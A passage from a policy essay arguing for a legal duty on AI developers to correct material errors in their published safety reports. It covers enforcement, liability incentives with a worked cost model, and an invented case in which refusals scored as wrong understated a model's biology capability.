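State attorneys general are the most practical enforcers in the United States for now. California's attorney general can already sue under SB 53, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, so each state would only have to add a correction duty to an existing law. The SEC has more experience with corrections but would be poorly suited to judge whether a biology test was sound. A specialist federal agency might eventually do better than either.

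The enforcer should be able to demand internal records and order a developer to publish a correction. It also needs to know who at the company is responsible. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which group inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' approval. It urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group. A correction duty should make each developer name a group that can issue a correction notice without executives' approval, since executives may have strong reasons to delay one.

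### Would developers test less?

A developer that has to correct mistakes in its safety reports may run fewer tests, publish fewer results and keep fewer records. The duty would then make the reports shorter instead of more accurate. Requiring certain tests, and treating a missing result as an error that must be corrected, would partly address this problem.

That doesn't fully answer the objection, because staff can run a required test without looking very hard. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that the problem lay deeper than particular rules or laws, in the companies' culture. A correction duty can't make people curious about their own mistakes, but it can avoid punishing them for looking for them.

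Outsiders can find some of what the staff miss, but they also have legal worries. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies' terms of service restricted benchmarking or banned competing uses in ways that could plausibly cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

Abraham and Bucknall want a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and so do Brundage and colleagues. In Brundage and colleagues' version, testers would have to disclose their findings responsibly, and developers couldn't sue them or suspend their accounts for this work. A correction duty would work much better with such a protection, because an outsider's complaint is one of the warning signs that trigger the duty.

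### Protection or strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for every material error, even if it had been careful and found the error itself. The alternative is to protect a developer from fines if it corrects its own errors promptly. The choice of rule affects whether a developer rechecks old results, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a published result has a 10% chance of being materially wrong, and rechecking it costs $200,000. If the developer doesn't recheck, outsiders have a one in four chance of finding any error, and the fine if they do is $20 million.

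| Rule | Expected cost of rechecking | Expected cost of not rechecking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2.2 million | $0.5 million |
| Actual knowledge, with protection | $0.2 million | $0 |
| Reasonable check, with protection | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |

Under strict liability, a developer that rechecks a report spends $200,000 and faces a 10% chance of a $20 million fine, for an expected cost of $2.2 million. A developer that doesn't recheck is fined only if an error exists and someone else finds it. The chance of that is 2.5%, so the expected cost is $500,000. Not rechecking therefore saves the developer $1.7 million on average.

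Protecting developers that correct their errors doesn't solve this by itself. If the duty covers only errors a developer actually knows about, a developer that never rechecks its reports has no duty to correct them and pays no penalty. Rechecking costs less than not rechecking only in the last row, where the developer is protected if it corrects the error and risks a penalty if it ignores a warning sign.

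The protection doesn't have to be complete. Let *p* be the chance of an error, *q* the chance that outsiders find it, *F* the full fine and *c* the cost of rechecking. If a developer that corrects its own error pays a smaller fine, *r*, then rechecking is still cheaper when:

pr + c < pqF, or r < qF − c/p

With the numbers above, *r* can be anything below $3 million. A regulator could therefore charge up to 15% of the full fine for a careless mistake without giving the developer a reason to avoid finding it.

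Strict liability does give developers more reason to get a report right the first time, because they pay for every error. The victims of an attack also suffer equally whether or not the developer was careful. Developers should therefore be protected from the regulator's fine but not from claims by people who were harmed. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that liability shields could make matters worse if a developer got broad protection in return for a shallow audit.

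Some industries also have limits on claims. A 1957 law caps what the American nuclear industry can owe after an accident, and Kierans and colleagues think caps could encourage AI developers to document their safety work. But they point out that the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident can do. A cap on liability seems too generous a reward for correcting a report, because correcting a report costs far less than running a reactor safely.

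A developer should also lose its protection if it published a claim it knew was false, or if it found an error and hid it. The calculation assumes that a developer always corrects the errors it finds. If a correction would cost $10 million in sales, the developer might be tempted to stay quiet, so the rule would still need the heavier fines for concealment discussed earlier.

### Keeping trivial corrections apart

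The rule should require developers to log every correction and issue a separate notice for material ones. Otherwise, a developer could hide a serious correction among fifty trivial ones.

Developers rarely make this distinction. Eight of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study kept public release notes or changelogs, but only two marked the changes that mattered for safety. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes that system cards list every security and safety problem fixed in the current version, each with an identifying number. Corrections could be numbered too, so that anyone who had cited a wrong score could cite the specific correction, and software could search for reports that still used the old figure.

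Developers would be tempted to put embarrassing corrections in the log instead of issuing a notice. An independent checker could review a sample of the log each year and tell the developer to issue a notice for any correction that needed one. This would catch serious corrections late, but the developer couldn't assume the log would go unread.

### Correcting reports without a common standard

AI developers have no common standard for how to run a test or what score counts as safe. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for presenting test results in a common form, leaves open whether a score is good enough for safety. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI, unlike finance, has no consensus on how big a change should prompt an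 auditor to re-examine a model.

Many corrections don't depend on such a standard. If a developer says it tested the released model but actually tested an earlier one, the statement is wrong under any method. The same is true if it miscounts answers or leaves out a result it promised to include. A regulator can check for these errors by comparing the report with the developer's records and published framework.

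The objection is much stronger when people dispute whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. The rule could require each developer to state in advance how it will run a test and which results will support which conclusion, so that a checker could compare the report with that plan. But this would also tempt developers to promise very little, and a vague framework makes it hard to prove that an error changed a conclusion. The Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds.

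A common standard would eventually have to define what developers must promise, and developers shouldn't write it alone. When Amodei asked for a limited exemption from competition law so that developers could agree on safety standards, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new regulation. A public body could avoid that problem by setting the standard after consulting developers and outside experts.

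### When the model has already gone

AI developers replace models so quickly that a correction may arrive after most people have switched to a newer one. Over 19 months in 2024 and 2025, DeepSeek made ten documented releases under the same name, deepseek-chat, or about one every two months. At that rate, a version could easily be replaced before a three-month investigation of it was finished.

This is a good reason to warn readers before the new figures are ready, but a weaker reason to leave the report uncorrected, because people still use old scores after a model is gone. If a model has disappeared completely and nothing current relies on its report, an entry in the log should be enough.

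Developers might prefer to put the correction in their next report. xAI did something similar in its Grok 4.1 model card, which, according to Abraham and Bucknall, explicitly corrected an error in earlier reporting. That is better than no correction, but the old report also needs a note.

### An invented case from discovery to correction

The case below and the rule that applies to it are invented. Under the rule, the developer has 30 days after learning of a problem to decide whether its report is reliable. It then has four business days to warn readers and 30 days from the warning to publish a corrected report.

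On 12 January 2027 a developer releases a model and its safety report. The model correctly answered 62 of 200 hard biology questions, or 31%. The developer's framework requires strong safeguards at 40%, so the developer uses weaker ones.

On 12 July, an engineer preparing the same test for the next model reads some old transcripts. She sees that the earlier model refused to answer 50 of the questions and that the scoring software marked each refusal as wrong. She records the problem that day.

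The developer presented 31% as a measure of what the model knows, which is misleading even if, as a colleague objects, the figure accurately records how the released model behaved. The threshold is about knowledge because an attacker may find a way around the model's refusals. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards. If this developer had done so, readers would have seen the difference.

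The group responsible for corrections can decide without a rerun. The model's score would stay at 31% if it knew none of the 50 answers and rise to 56% if it knew them all. It needed only 18 of the 50, or 36%, to reach the threshold, and it got 41% of the other 150 questions right. On 14 July the group concludes that readers should no longer rely on the score or on the conclusion about biological risk.

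The developer publishes its notice on 16 July, two business days before the deadline. The same day, it adds a filter for requests about dangerous pathogens and limits advanced biology work to customers whose identity it has checked. The invented rule requires the safeguards that the framework would require above the threshold, while SB 53 would require them only if the framework did. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law itself doesn't oblige a company to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use.

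A government might want to stop the model completely. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds, within days of its release. In the invented case, the regulator instead decides the filter is enough for two weeks, because the developer can show that the filter blocks nearly all the requests in a separate test.

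By 30 July the developer has rerun the biology test on a version of the model that is identical except that it wasn't trained to refuse. This version answers 92 of the 200 questions correctly, or 46%, including 30 of the 50 that the original version refused. With 200 questions, chance could plausibly move the result by about seven points either way, so the model's real ability might be slightly below the 40% threshold. The developer still treats the model as above the threshold, because its framework uses the measured score.

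An outside evaluator repeats the test and confirms the result on 11 August. Two days later the developer publishes the corrected report with the evaluator's letter:

| Item | As first published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62 of 200 (31%) | 92 of 200 (46%) |
| Refusals marked wrong | 50, not mentioned | None |
| Position against the 40% threshold | Below | Above |
| Strong safeguards | Not required | Required, and in place since 16 July |

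The developer had used the same scoring software for a smaller model. A rerun raises that model's score from 18% to 27%, which is still below the threshold. The developer corrects the figure and records the correction in the log without issuing a separate notice.

### The same case under two rules

In the records, the evaluator finds a message that an outside researcher sent through the developer's complaint form on 15 March. She reported that the model refused about a quarter of the biology questions she gave it, attached her transcripts, and asked how the published test had scored refusals. She received an automatic reply, and nobody read her message.

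Suppose the full fine is $20 million, but a developer that eventually corrects its own error pays no more than $3 million. In one version of the rule, the duty to correct begins when the developer actually knows about the error, and in the other it begins when a warning sign should have prompted a check.

| | Actual-knowledge version | Reasonable-check version |
|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | 12 July | 15 March |
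| Last day to decide | 11 August | 14 April |
| Last day to warn readers | 20 July, since the group decided early | 20 April |
| Warning on 16 July | On time | 87 days late |
| Fine | None | Up to $3 million |

Under the first version, the regulator confirms that the safeguards work and that the developer now reports refusals separately, then closes the case on 29 October without a fine. Under the second, it closes the case the same day with a $2 million fine. Under either version, the board can still consider recovering executives' launch bonuses.

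The first version is reasonable if the developer receives thousands of complaints, most of them mistaken. The researcher had used her own questions and hadn't shown that the published score was wrong. If every message started a legal deadline, the safety team could have little time for anything else.

The reasonable-check version is better in this case because her complaint was specific and came with evidence, and somebody could have checked it in an afternoon by reading the old transcripts. Ignoring it left the model without strong safeguards for about three months longer than necessary. If she had written only that the model seemed to know a lot of biology, the clock should have started on 12 July under either version.

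The developer could perhaps have noticed 50 refusals before it published the report in January. Failing to notice them would not count as a late correction under either version. If the developer was careless, the regulator can use the existing ban on false statements, under which it considers whether the original claim was reasonable.
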